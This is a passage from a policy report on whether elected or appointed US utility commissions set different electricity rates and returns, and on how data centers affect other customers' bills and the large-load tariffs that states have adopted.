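When Guerriero controlled for the election of judges, most of the difference in pass-through of fuel costs between elected and appointed commissions disappeared. In his simple regression, a 1-cent increase in fuel costs raised household rates by 0.70 cents under appointed commissions and 0.59 cents under elected ones, and chance could explain the difference. For 1970 to 1983, the years of the oil crises, the figures were 0.97 and 0.76 cents, and the difference was clearly significant. His preferred method gives 1.25 and 0.76 cents for the same years.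 He writes that pass-through under elected commissions was one third of the level under appointed ones, but his coefficients imply about 60%. He found no significant difference for industrial customers in either period.

Guerriero's explanation is that rising fuel prices make a regulator's job more valuable to its holder, who then has more reason to defend it at the polls. A simpler explanation is that voters notice rates when they rise quickly. Under either explanation, electing commissioners should matter more during an expensive building boom than at other times.

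### Bond ratings and allowed returns

If elected commissions hold rates down at investors' expense, the utilities they regulate should be financially weaker. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle examined the bond ratings of a selection of investor-owned utilities from 1979 to 1983, another period of fast-rising costs. According to Besley, they found lower ratings where voters elected the commission, which is consistent with tighter profit margins.

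A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, and customers eventually pay the interest, though the amounts are modest. In the earlier example of a $1 billion power plant, lenders supply $500 million, so an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest would add $1.25 million to a first-year cost of $150 million.

The allowed return on equity is a more direct measure of how a commission treats shareholders, because commissioners set it themselves, with wide discretion. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected the significant rate cases of US electric and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022 and examined which features of a commission were associated with higher returns. The next table shows the estimated difference in allowed return, in percentage points, between a fully elected commission and a fully appointed one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

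| What the comparison allows for | Rate cases | Elected minus appointed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision | 3,384 | +0.11 | −0.15 to +0.36 |
| Date and size of utility, from 1990 | 2,068 | +0.23 | −0.14 to +0.60 |
| Date, company and state | 3,384 | +0.69 | −0.10 to +1.48 |
| Date, company, state and size, from 1990 | 2,068 | +0.83 | −0.51 to +2.16 |

In all four estimates, elected commissions allowed higher returns, the opposite of what the theories predict. Only the third estimate is statistically significant at even the lenient 10% level, so the results don't prove that elections benefit shareholders. The third and fourth estimates also depend on a handful of states, because they control for each state's usual level of returns and so only states whose mix of elected and appointed commissioners changed can contribute.

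The first row is the most informative because its range is the narrowest. It makes a reduction of more than about 0.15 percentage points in the allowed return unlikely. At today's average allowed return of 9.84%, and with RMI's estimate of the return's share of bills, 0.15 points is about 0.3% of a bill. To reduce bills by 5% through the allowed return alone, a commission would have to cut it by 2.5 to 3.3 points, and nothing in these data suggests that elected commissions have made cuts that large.

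A commission can reduce a utility's profits without lowering its allowed return, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that the returns utilities earn tend to be close to the allowed returns, which leaves limited room for such reductions. If rates are lower in states that elect their commissioners, much of the difference probably comes from costs, and a good part of those costs may be unrelated to who sits on the commission.

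The method of selection may have such a faint measured effect because commissions copy one another. Regulators commonly compare a proposed return with what other US utilities receive, often in the same region. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also find that approved returns cluster at whole numbers, which suggests that commissions use rules of thumb. Elected and appointed commissioners who look at the same recent decisions will tend to reach similar figures.

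The same regressions found a clearer effect from how cases were resolved. Commissions allowed returns about 0.3 percentage points lower in fully litigated cases than in cases the parties settled. Elected and appointed commissions both seem to have overpaid shareholders, by far more than the two groups differed from each other. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that allowed returns exceeded the cost of equity by one to five percentage points over the past three decades, depending on the benchmark. They put the cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion that includes RMI's estimate of $5.9 billion.

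The same paper gives a rough measure of the hold-up problem. A one-point increase in the gap between the allowed return and the cost of equity led utilities to own 3 to 4% more capital, so a return 0.15 points lower would reduce a utility's capital by about half a percent. That is too little to determine whether a state has enough power plants for data centers, but the estimate does not cover a utility that fears a commission will disallow an entire plant.

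### Campaign money and elections for governor

Utilities can also try to influence the politicians who appoint regulators. Until 2005, the federal Public Utility Holding Company Act barred many large utility groups from giving company money to political campaigns. Its repeal made such gifts legal in 30 states, but the other 20 still banned them under state law. *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence* (Van Orden 2022) uses this change to compare allowed returns in the two groups of states between 2000 and 2015.

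After repeal, commissions in the 30 states allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points higher than they would have if returns had moved as they did in the other 20. Van Orden estimates that each dollar given to state parties brought utilities $9 in extra returns. When he excluded states that elect their commissioners, the estimated increase in allowed returns rose to 0.55 points. He concludes that elected commissions appear less open to this kind of influence, because their members don't owe their jobs to the politicians who receive the money.

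The logic is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. The two estimates differ by 0.1 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.2. Van Orden had only 39 decisions from electing states, too few to estimate the effect there separately. He also counts South Carolina as an electing state, although its legislators choose the commissioners, so donations to politicians should have an effect there. The main result is also uncertain. Some utility groups were exempt from the federal ban and could already donate where state law allowed it. Their allowed returns were already rising faster in those states before 2005, so something other than the repeal may have raised returns there.

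Utilities can also use money to influence elected commissioners. Van Orden discounts this possibility because the utilities in his data gave commissioners only $110,231 in 16 years, all of it in Louisiana and Oklahoma. Floodlight's total of more than $13.5 million over a decade covers later years and includes fossil fuel interests, but it is so much larger that Van Orden's figure is little reason to dismiss the possibility.

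Many states also have a consumer advocate, an official who argues for customers in rate cases. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that commissions allow lower returns on equity when an advocate takes part, according to Van Orden. A study must account for advocates, as well as Gormley's consumer groups, before it attributes a difference in returns to elections. A state that appoints its regulators may get some of the supposed benefits of elections by hiring an advocate.

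Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, studied the timing of rates instead of their level. Using data on 339 investor-owned and 691 city-owned utilities from 1990 to 2014, he found that investor-owned utilities' prices were 0.7% lower, or about a dollar on a $150 monthly bill, in years when a state elected its governor. The effect was larger in states that newspaper reporters had rated as more corrupt.

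The dip also appeared larger under appointed commissions, as one would expect if governors pressure the people they appoint, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Investor-owned utilities under elected commissions made up only 3% of the sample. In older data, from 1964 to 1979, Boylan found the dip only in states with appointed commissions.

This fits poorly with Besley and Coate's model, in which governors can safely ignore electricity because few people base their vote on it. Someone in state government evidently thought it was worth holding rates down before an election. But a one-year dip of 0.7% costs a utility very little, and the state could still treat it generously in the other three years.

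### Prices that voters don't see

Telephone regulation is a useful comparison because the same commissions set both the monthly charge for local service, which every household sees, and the rent a competing phone company pays to use the established company's line into a customer's home, which hardly anyone sees. Established companies generally want that rent to be high.

Quast studied 117 decisions on these rents between 1996 and 2004. The average rent was about $16 a month. Among commissions with a Democratic majority, elected ones set rents almost $2 higher than appointed ones, a difference significant at the 10% level. The method of selection made little difference among commissions with a Republican majority, and party made little difference among appointed commissions. Quast cites three earlier studies that also found higher rents under elected commissions.

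By contrast, household phone charges in 79 cities were somewhat lower under elected commissions, though the difference could be due to chance. Besley reports that an older study by Susan Smart, using data from 1985, found lower telephone rates in states that elect their regulators. Quast suggests that elected Democrats may have used the obscure price to make peace with companies they had antagonized over household charges.

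Elected commissions made only about a fifth of the 117 decisions, so the finding rests on about two dozen cases, and telephone companies in the 1990s were in a different position from electric utilities today. Still, it suggests that commissioners who need votes may not be strict about everything. Household electric rates resemble the monthly phone charge, while a special contract between a utility and a data center is more like the rent on the line, because few voters will ever read its terms.

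### What the industrial results imply for a data center

The estimates for industrial customers are the most relevant to data centers, and they differ between studies. Besley and Coate found no gap in industrial rates significant at the 5% level, but found that electing states passed through only half as much of a change in costs as appointing states. Guerriero found lower industrial rates in electing states but no difference in pass-through. A University of Missouri master's thesis, *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, examined electricity and gas prices and gas rate cases, and found some evidence of decisions that favored residential and industrial customers.

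None of this suggests that elected commissions have charged industry more to charge households less. In Guerriero's simple regression, the discounts were 14% for households and 13% for both kinds of business. If commissions had shifted costs from voters to companies, industry would have received a smaller discount or none. Similar discounts for everybody would result if elected commissions were strict with utilities on all rates, or if power were cheaper to produce in those states.

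Even discounts as large as the high estimates would matter little to a company choosing a site, because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. By Epoch AI's figures, a 13% discount on industrial rates would reduce the total annual cost by about 0.9%, and Guerriero's implausible 22% would reduce it by about 1.5%.

A data center also might not pay close to the average industrial rate. The studies calculate that rate by dividing utilities' revenue from industrial customers by the amount of electricity sold to those customers, so it depends partly on who the customers are. A state with large factories that run day and night will have a low average, because steady customers cost less to serve. Most of these factories were already there when the commission set their rates. A new data center may be bigger than any of them, may require its own power plants, and may pay under a special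 contract or a large-load tariff.

The data are also old. Besley and Coate's and Guerriero's data both end in 1997, before most of the states that now let customers choose their electricity supplier had begun to do so. Boylan's data end in 2014 and Van Orden's in 2015. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cover rate cases up to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they measure return on equity rather than what large customers pay.

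## Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

A commissioner who favors households has reason to resist data centers only if they make other customers' electricity more expensive. If data centers make it cheaper, the same commissioner should compete for them. Most of the studies that try to measure this appeared in 2026, and they disagree about whether data centers raise or lower what other customers pay.

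### Two opposite effects

A data center pays part of the cost of the plants and lines a utility already has, which lowers the average rate, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion plant. But it may also require new plants and lines or compete with other customers for scarce power, either of which raises the average rate.

Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has costs of $2.4 billion, so its average rate is 12 cents. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours at 9 cents each. The table uses invented numbers to show four possible results.

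| Source of the data center's power | Added cost | Average rate for all customers | Rate for everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, at 4 cents per kWh | $80 million | 11.3 cents | 11.5 cents |
| New plants and lines, at 9 cents | $180 million | 11.7 cents | 12.0 cents |
| Expensive new plants and lines, at 15 cents | $300 million | 12.3 cents | 12.6 cents |
| A tight market, at 5 cents, with everybody else's power costing 1 cent more | $300 million | 12.3 cents | 12.6 cents |

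The average rate falls whenever the added cost per kilowatt-hour is below the old average of 12 cents. Other customers gain only if the data center pays more than the cost it adds. In the second row, the data center's low rate pulls the average down, but nobody else saves anything. In the last row, the data center pays nearly twice the cost of its own power, but everybody else's rate still goes up.

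### The highway study

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered household rates, meaning the price households paid per unit of electricity. They use yearly state data from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers, not counting cryptocurrency mines. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

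Companies may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. The paper therefore uses an instrument, the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the interstates, so states with more planned highway got more data centers. The paper also controls for population and economic output. Like Guerriero's instruments, this one works only if it has no other connection with electricity rates.

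The paper's main estimate is that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6%. Its other estimates are smaller. The next table applies each of them to the same growth, so the figures are approximate.

| Comparison | Change in household rates | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| States in the same region, with the instrument, 2015–2024 | −5.6% | −19% to −2.2% |
| States in the same region, with the instrument, 2019–2024 | −2.7% | −5.4% to −1.0% |
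| States in the same region, without the instrument | −0.2% | −0.8% to +0.5% |
| Each state with its own past, without the instrument | −0.5% | −0.8% to −0.2% |
| Year-to-year changes, with the instrument | 0.0% | −0.3% to +0.3% |

The 6% comes from applying the estimate for the whole decade to growth in its second half. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone gives about half as much.

The instrument isn't convincing. The 1947 plan never changes, so it can only be used to compare states with one another. Besley and Coate's $60 estimate has the same weakness. The paper compares states within 16 regions, but California, Florida, New York and Texas are each the only state in their region, so they have no comparison state. Virginia, which has the most data centers, is compared only with North and South Carolina.

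Among states with similar populations and output, the ones with more planned highway tend to be large and thinly populated. They may have cheap coal or wind nearby, or need more miles of power line per customer, and either would affect rates even without data centers. Watten and colleagues don't report whether these states already had lower rates in the 1990s, which would be a useful check. They find that year-to-year growth in data centers has no measurable effect on rates, and suggest that the savings take time to arrive, but this result would also appear if the states with more highway had always had cheaper power.

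A 6% reduction is also larger than the paper's own theory implies. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as five years earlier, so their growth added roughly 2.5% to national sales. The paper's rule of thumb is that 10% more demand lowers average prices by 5% when the grid has spare capacity, so 2.5% more demand should lower them by about 1.25%. Households provide about half of utilities' revenue, so if they received the entire saving, their rates would fall by 2.5%. Even if the extra power had cost nothing to supply, their rates would fall by only about 5%.

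The estimate that compares each state with its own past, about half a percent, is easier to believe, though companies may still have chosen states where rates were about to grow slowly. In another result of similar size in the paper, household prices tend to be about 0.1% lower when a state's sales to businesses rise by 1%. Part of this association may arise because businesses use less power or leave when rates go up, a possibility Watten and colleagues acknowledge for a similar pattern in utilities' costs.

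### States where demand grew

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared electricity prices and sales across states from 2019 to 2025 in *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026). Inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in states where demand grew fastest and rise where it shrank. In North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, business demand rose sharply and prices fell for both households and businesses. The exception was the region served by PJM, which runs the grid and power markets in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

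This summary of the results comes from *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm E3. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. The report is most useful as a guide to other research.

The state pattern is a correlation that other causes could easily produce. In California, for example, the average price rose by nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, mostly because of wildfires, while demand fell. High prices also reduce demand. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, used regressions to control for wildfires, storms, gas prices and other factors. But their method doesn't address companies choosing states with cheap electricity, which is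 why Watten and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable.

### Counties with a first data center

In *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, Georgia Tech economists Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. They found that electricity prices rose by about 5% in counties where the utility's territory was small enough to isolate the data center's effect.

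According to Beer and colleagues, the underlying paper covers data center openings from 2010 to 2024 and compares prices three years before and after. Industrial rates rose by 6.6%, and residential and commercial rates by 3.6% each. A 3.6% increase adds $5.40 to a $150 monthly bill. In counties that shared a utility with many others, the estimates were weaker or not significant. Yue and Zeng think this is because such a utility spreads its costs over a wide area, so data for one county can't capture them.

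The result is probably weak evidence about the disputes that commissions now face. The median first data center in the study drew 10 megawatts, a fiftieth as much as the 500-megawatt data center in the earlier example. Many utilities with small territories are city-owned or cooperatives, whose rates most commissions don't set. And counties that attract a data center may already be growing faster than others, which could require new lines and raise rates even without the data center.

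Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) make that last objection to Yue and Zeng in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. In their own study of about 3,000 counties from 1995 to 2020, they find that data centers raised electricity prices. They use two instruments. One combines a county's distance from long-haul fiber routes with the growth of data centers in China, and the other combines its share of the urban college population in 1980 with growth in the rest of the world.

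The paper's estimate for a county that gets a data center is hard to accept. The paper describes its price figures as percentage changes, which would mean the average county's price rose by 3.8% in 25 years. US prices actually rose by more than half, from about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 10.6. The figures make sense only as dollars, so the average increase was 3.8 cents. The data center estimate is then 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than a third of the average price in 2020.

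The effect nearly vanishes when Alvarez and colleagues compare only counties in the same state, which suggests that their main estimate reflects lasting differences between states. This comparison can't rule out an effect, though, because a utility that spreads its costs over a whole state would raise rates in counties with and without data centers alike. Alvarez and colleagues and Watten and colleagues both rely partly on where fiber runs but reach opposite conclusions, so at least one team has probably mistaken some other difference between places for an effect of data centers.

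### Larger data centers and slower construction

Even if data centers did lower rates slightly before 2025, they may not continue to. From 2015 to 2024, companies added between 1.1 and 6.2 gigawatts of data center capacity a year across the country. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that Meta now plans 5 gigawatts at one site in Louisiana. They write that such sites can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years.

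The wait for new plants may be a bigger problem than the cost of building them. Watten and colleagues put the fixed cost of a new gas plant at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The recent 60% rise in construction costs and a 15% reserve bring that to just under 4 cents. Generating the power costs perhaps another 4 cents, based on wholesale prices in the Northeast a decade ago. The total of 8 cents is well below the average retail rate at that time, 12 cents, so a utility that can get a turbine could still serve a data center and lower its average rate. But the calculation leaves out the cost of new transmission lines, and a developer who wants power before the turbine arrives has to compete for existing supply.

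Crampes and Estache (2026) use a simple model in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* to show that existing customers are likely to be worse off in the short run. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. They add that if utilities build for data centers that never open, or that use less power than expected, the cost will be spread over fewer sales.

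### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. Utilities and other suppliers must buy enough of this capacity for their customers. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. After the governor of Pennsylvania intervened, a cap kept the price below about $340 in the following two auctions. E3 estimates that the price would have exceeded $500 without the cap.

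Expected peak demand rose by only 3.2 gigawatts between the first two auctions, to 153 gigawatts, and data centers accounted for about 93% of the growth. E3 reconstructed the auctions and divided the $241 increase among its causes:

- higher peak demand added $121;
- plant retirements and other changes in supply added $89;
- changes to the rules, such as giving gas plants less credit for reliability, added $82;
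- two smaller changes subtracted $50.

Demand therefore accounts for about half of the net increase. Any such division is partly arbitrary, because the causes reinforce one another. The same 3.2 gigawatts would have cost much less if plants hadn't been closing. But the estimate is unlikely to exaggerate the effect of data centers, because the group that paid for it has an interest in playing that effect down.

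A household that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the system peaks, and whose supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price, pays about $220 more a year because of the increase. Higher demand accounts for $110 of that, or about $9 a month. Some of the money pays for capacity to serve data centers that may never open, because the auction uses forecasts, and PJM has said that its current forecast is probably too high.

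Not every household in the region pays this higher price. Customers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had some of the largest rate increases, according to E3's summary of Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), a report for the utilities' trade group. Customers of Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, noticed little change because Dominion owns power plants, so it earns the higher price as well as paying it.

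The clearest evidence that data centers have raised household bills comes from PJM, but none of the nine states with elected electricity regulators belongs to it. Most large utilities in those states own their power plants, so a shortage of generating capacity is more likely to raise bills through rate cases for new plants, where commissioners have more control over who pays.

### Average rates and the division of costs

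An average rate can fall while households pay more. In the second row of the first table, new plants and lines cost 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and the average rate falls from 12 cents to 11.7. If the data center paid 6 cents under a special contract instead of 9, the average would still be 11.7 cents, but other customers' rate would rise to 12.3. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare what data centers pay with what it costs to serve them.

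Beer and colleagues write that no quantitative study has found that other customers subsidized data centers. Two of the main studies behind this statement are E3's own. Amazon paid for one of them, which examined Amazon's data centers in four utility territories in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. On average, each data center paid $3.4 million more than the added cost of serving it. The study's projections to 2030 considered each data center in isolation, so they left out the combined effect of many data centers on power prices.

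The finding is also compatible with higher bills. E3 defines a cost shift as a failure to charge customers for the costs they cause. If data centers drive up the capacity price and pay it like everyone else, they may be paying their full share under the usual rules, but households' bills still go up.

Who pays for transmission lines is harder to trace. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 local transmission projects for data centers in seven PJM states in 2024, costing about $4.36 billion in total. Utilities described only six of them as having no cost to other customers. Beer and colleagues point out that the data centers may have covered part of the cost of the others through special contracts or other payments that don't appear in the filings.

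Forecasts from utilities and regulators are more favorable. Pacific Gas & Electric in California estimates that each gigawatt of new demand can lower its customers' bills by 1%. In Georgia, the expected benefit for households is $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031. Both figures depend on data centers opening on time and continuing to pay their bills.

E3's other study, for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, found no significant shift of costs from data centers to households in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. But it also concluded that rapid growth was unlikely to lower rates in the near term, and that Virginia's method of dividing costs among customer classes could stop working well. Commissions update each class's share only periodically. If data centers grow quickly between updates, they can pay too little and households too much until the next update,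 even under a fair formula.

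## How elected and appointed commissions have treated data centers

Commissions have tried to keep other customers from paying the costs of serving data centers, mainly by approving large-load tariffs. Beer and colleagues list 38 new tariffs and contracts for large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026) counts 77 tariffs and service rules in 36 states, and regulators had approved 51 of them by the end of March 2026. Neither list compares elected and appointed commissions, so a comparison has to begin with individual decisions.

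So far, the written rules of elected and appointed commissions look much alike, though in theory elected commissions should be stricter, because charging a data center more loses a commissioner hardly any votes. A clearer difference is that the elected commissions of Georgia, Louisiana and Arizona leave more to contracts between a utility and a single customer, and the public may never see the terms.

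### How a large-load tariff works

Most large-load tariffs have five parts:

- a threshold in megawatts above which the terms apply (nearly always 25 or less before 2025, as Lindemann and Haynes found, but between 50 and 150 in about two-thirds of the tariffs that regulators approved that year);
- a long contract, often 12 to 15 years, during which the customer's reserved power may ramp up in steps;
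- a minimum payment, usually for 60 to 90% of the reserved power, whether or not the customer uses it;
- collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, which the utility can take if the customer stops paying;
- an exit fee for leaving before the contract ends.

Suppose the 500-megawatt data center from the earlier example reserves its full capacity, and the utility charges $25,000 a month per megawatt. The full charge is $150 million a year, which is what the $1 billion power plant costs in its first year. But business is worse than expected, and the data center never draws more than 250 megawatts. The other customers have to cover whatever it doesn't pay. Households make up half of those customers' peak demand, so a million households pay half of the shortfall.

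| Minimum payment | Power the data center pays for | Its yearly payment | Shortfall | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 MW | $75 million | $75 million | $37.50 |
| 60% | 300 MW | $90 million | $60 million | $30.00 |
| 80% | 400 MW | $120 million | $30 million | $15.00 |
| 85% | 425 MW | $127.5 million | $22.5 million | $11.25 |
| 90% | 450 MW | $135 million | $15 million | $7.50 |

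These figures assume that the utility can't sell the idle power elsewhere. If it can, the other customers lose less, which is one argument for a minimum below 100%. But many tariffs let a customer give up a fifth of its reserved power without a fee. If a data center cuts its reservation from 500 megawatts to 400, an 85% minimum requires it to pay for only 340.

The exit fee matters more if the data center closes. Suppose it closes five years into a 12-year contract, when $833 million of the plant's cost is still in the rate base. With an 85% minimum, a fee equal to 36 months of minimum payments would be $382.5 million, less than half the remaining cost. A fee covering all seven remaining years would be $892.5 million, enough to pay off the plant if the utility receives the money at once.

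Utilities ask for collateral as well as exit fees because a bankrupt developer won't pay the fee. A data center that completes a 15-year contract can still leave costs unrecovered, because half the cost of a plant with a 30-year life is still in the rate base at that point.

### Ohio, Indiana and Virginia

AEP Ohio, which had stopped accepting new requests from data centers, proposed a special tariff for them in 2024. Large technology companies fought it. In July 2025 Ohio's commission, whose members the governor appoints, adopted the tariff with the support of its own staff and the state's consumer advocate. The commission warned that other customers "could experience a significant rate shock" if AEP Ohio built new lines and the data centers didn't come.

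The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), which compares such tariffs across the country, lists the terms. A data center above 25 megawatts must sign a 12-year contract and, after a four-year ramp, pay for at least 85% of its reserved power. It must also prove that it controls a site and, unless it has strong credit and plenty of cash, post collateral worth half of its minimum payments over the whole contract.

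Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30,000 megawatts. The queue then fell to about 13,000, according to a summary of a regulators' meeting by NARUC (2026), and by February 2026 developers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts. Many of the projects that left the queue were probably never serious, because developers often request power for the same project in several states. Strict terms haven't driven away every big project. *Large Load Projects and Tariffs*, a list from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, includes a planned data center campus at Piketon, Ohio, with up to 10 gigawatts of generation. One of the partners is to pay $4.2 billion for new transmission.

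Ohio does not fit the theory neatly. Its appointed commission sided with households and other businesses against some of the richest companies in the world, but it also sided with the utility, which had proposed the tariff and had its own reasons to want guaranteed revenue.

In Indiana, by contrast, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the settlement on Indiana Michigan Power's tariff, along with the state's consumer advocate and a citizens' group. The state commission, whose members the governor appoints, approved the settlement in February 2025. It added one condition, that any cut of more than 20% in a customer's reserved power needs the commission's approval. The three companies also agreed to fund home weatherization with $500,000 a year for five years, according to *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (Lindemann, 2026).

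The New Mexico survey lists the Indiana tariff's minimum payment as 90%. That may be the utility's original proposal, and the final figure may be 80%. In the example, the difference is $15 million a year.

Virginia has far more data centers than either state but acted later. In November 2025 its commission, which the legislature chooses, created the GS-5 rate class for Dominion Energy customers that reserve at least 25 megawatts and use that capacity steadily. These customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity they reserve, but only 60% of the generation. A lower minimum is less risky for generation than for power lines because Dominion can sell unused generation in PJM's market.

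Dominion also requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for the data center in the example. Good credit can reduce this by up to 70%, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral every year. The contract terms apply only to customers who sign and start service in 2027 or later, so they don't bind Virginia's existing data centers.

### Georgia

Georgia's elected commission acted earlier than all three, in January 2025. Its staff negotiated new rules for customers above 100 megawatts, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *147th Annual Report* (2026). Contracts can now run for 15 years instead of the usual five, with minimum payments and an exit fee. Customers may also have to pay for power plants and lines while Georgia Power is still building them. The commission reviews every contract.

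Beer and colleagues present these protections as requirements, but the New Mexico survey describes the Georgia order as allowing Georgia Power to add terms beyond its standard ones. If the survey is right, how well households are protected depends on each contract. AEP Ohio's minimum payment is public, but Georgia's rules don't seem to set one.

The public copy of Georgia Power's contract to supply a huge OpenAI data center is entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026). Georgia Power says the deal will put $15 a month of "downward pressure" on bills. It means that revenue from data centers will offset other increases, so a bill that would otherwise go up by $20 a month would still go up by $5. Outsiders can't check the $15 figure without knowing what OpenAI pays.

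Beer and colleagues argue that regulators can still oversee confidential terms, since they usually see them and can test whether the revenue covers the cost. But Eberle and Kadoch (2026) write in *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* that nondisclosure agreements limit what both regulators and the public know about data centers. Even if regulators see everything, voters can't judge a commissioner by a price that is hidden from them. Quast's telephone study found that elected commissions were generous to companies in this situation.

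Georgia made a larger decision in late 2025, when it approved new supply that included about 7,900 megawatts for new large customers. The real estate firm CBRE, cited by Beer and colleagues, counted 1,459 megawatts of data centers in the Atlanta market at the end of that year and another 2,076 under construction. CBRE may have left out some data centers that companies build for their own use. Still, Georgia approved power for far more data centers than it had, and Georgia Power had not yet signed contracts for much of that power. At the time of the approval, two of the five commissioners had just lost their seats and were about to leave office.

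### Louisiana and Arizona

Louisiana's elected commission handles large projects one at a time. At the meeting that NARUC summarized, regulators heard that Louisiana makes large customers finance all the infrastructure they need, including new power plants. This was meant to explain how the commission could approve a major project in under nine months, since there is less to investigate if other customers aren't paying.

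The best-known case is Meta's data center in Richland Parish. Beer and colleagues list a 15-year contract between Meta and Entergy Louisiana that includes minimum payments, partial upfront payment for construction, and an exit fee for the months left on the contract.

How well this protects other customers depends on what "finance" means. If Meta pays for a power plant up front, other customers are protected whatever happens later. If Meta pays through its monthly bills, a 30-year plant is only half paid off when the 15-year contract ends, and Entergy needs Meta to renew or another buyer to take the power. The minimum payments and exit fee suggest that Meta pays at least part of the cost through its monthly bills. In that case, "If the customer pays, no ratepayer is at risk" would be true only until the contract ends.

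Arizona's elected commission has moved more slowly. It opened an inquiry in 2025 and held its first workshop in April 2026. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026), members discussed a statewide tariff that utilities would combine with individual contracts, but had not yet adopted one. In December 2025, the commission approved a contract between Tucson Electric Power and the developer of a data center near Tucson. The 10-year contract includes an 18-month ramp-up period and requires the developer to pay for infrastructure that serves only its site.

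Arizona Public Service, another large utility, has asked the commission to approve stricter rates for data centers. The commission scheduled hearings for May and June 2026. Salt River Project, which serves much of the Phoenix area, doesn't need the commission's permission because its own board sets its prices. It already makes customers of 20 megawatts or more pay for about 80% of their forecast demand.

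The Arizona commissioners want both to protect households and to attract data centers. Chairman Nick Myers said that other states were losing data centers while Arizona was gaining them, and that with the right contracts these customers could "help drive down rates". Commissioner Kevin Thompson, who started the inquiry, said that new growth must keep paying for the demands it creates.

### The terms side by side

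The New Mexico survey and the list by Beer and colleagues supply most of the terms in this table.

| Utility | Commission | Applies to | Contract | Minimum payment | Exit fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | Elected | Over 100 MW | Up to 15 years | Varies by contract | Rest of contract |
| Entergy Louisiana | Elected | Meta | 15 years | Yes, level not listed | Rest of contract |
| Tucson Electric Power | Elected | One project of about 286 MW | 10 years | Yes, level not listed | 36 months |
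| AEP Ohio | Appointed | Over 25 MW | 12 years, with ramp | 85% | 36 months |
| Indiana Michigan Power | Appointed | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW in total | 12 years, after a ramp of up to 5 | 90%, or possibly 80% | 36 months |
| Dominion Energy Virginia | Appointed | 25 MW, with steady use | 14 years, with ramp | 85% for lines, 60% for generation | Rest of contract |

Georgia and Louisiana, which elect their commissioners, are at least as strict on contract length and exit fees as Ohio and Indiana, which appoint theirs. In the worked example, a fee covering the rest of the contract was more than twice as large as a 36-month fee. The minimum payment protects households if a data center stays open but uses little power. The sources give no minimum-payment percentage for the states with elected commissions, so the two groups can't be compared on this term.

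Using all 38 entries in E3's list allows a broader comparison. E3 doesn't sort the entries by how states choose their commissioners, so the figures below are this report's own tally. They exclude Nebraska, whose commission doesn't set electric rates.

| | Elected (9 states) | Appointed (40 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 5 | 33 |
| States with at least one entry | 4 (44%) | 17 (43%) |
| States with an entry before 2025 | 1 (11%) | 5 (13%) |
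| Entries with a listed exit fee | 3 | 4 |

By this count, elected commissions did not adopt protections earlier or later than appointed ones. But with only nine states in the elected group, one new tariff could change the group's share with protections by 11 percentage points. The list also omits Indiana Michigan Power's tariff and GS-5, and seven of the entries for states with appointed commissions are agreements between one Illinois utility and individual developers.

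The row on exit fees, which seems to favor the elected states, is the least reliable because a blank in E3's list may only mean that nobody recorded the fee. Two of the five entries from elected states are South Dakota's. Neither has a listed exit fee, and their contracts last only two and three years. Judging by their names, both are for customers who agree to cut their use when power is short. A utility doesn't need to build a plant for such customers, so a short contract is less risky.

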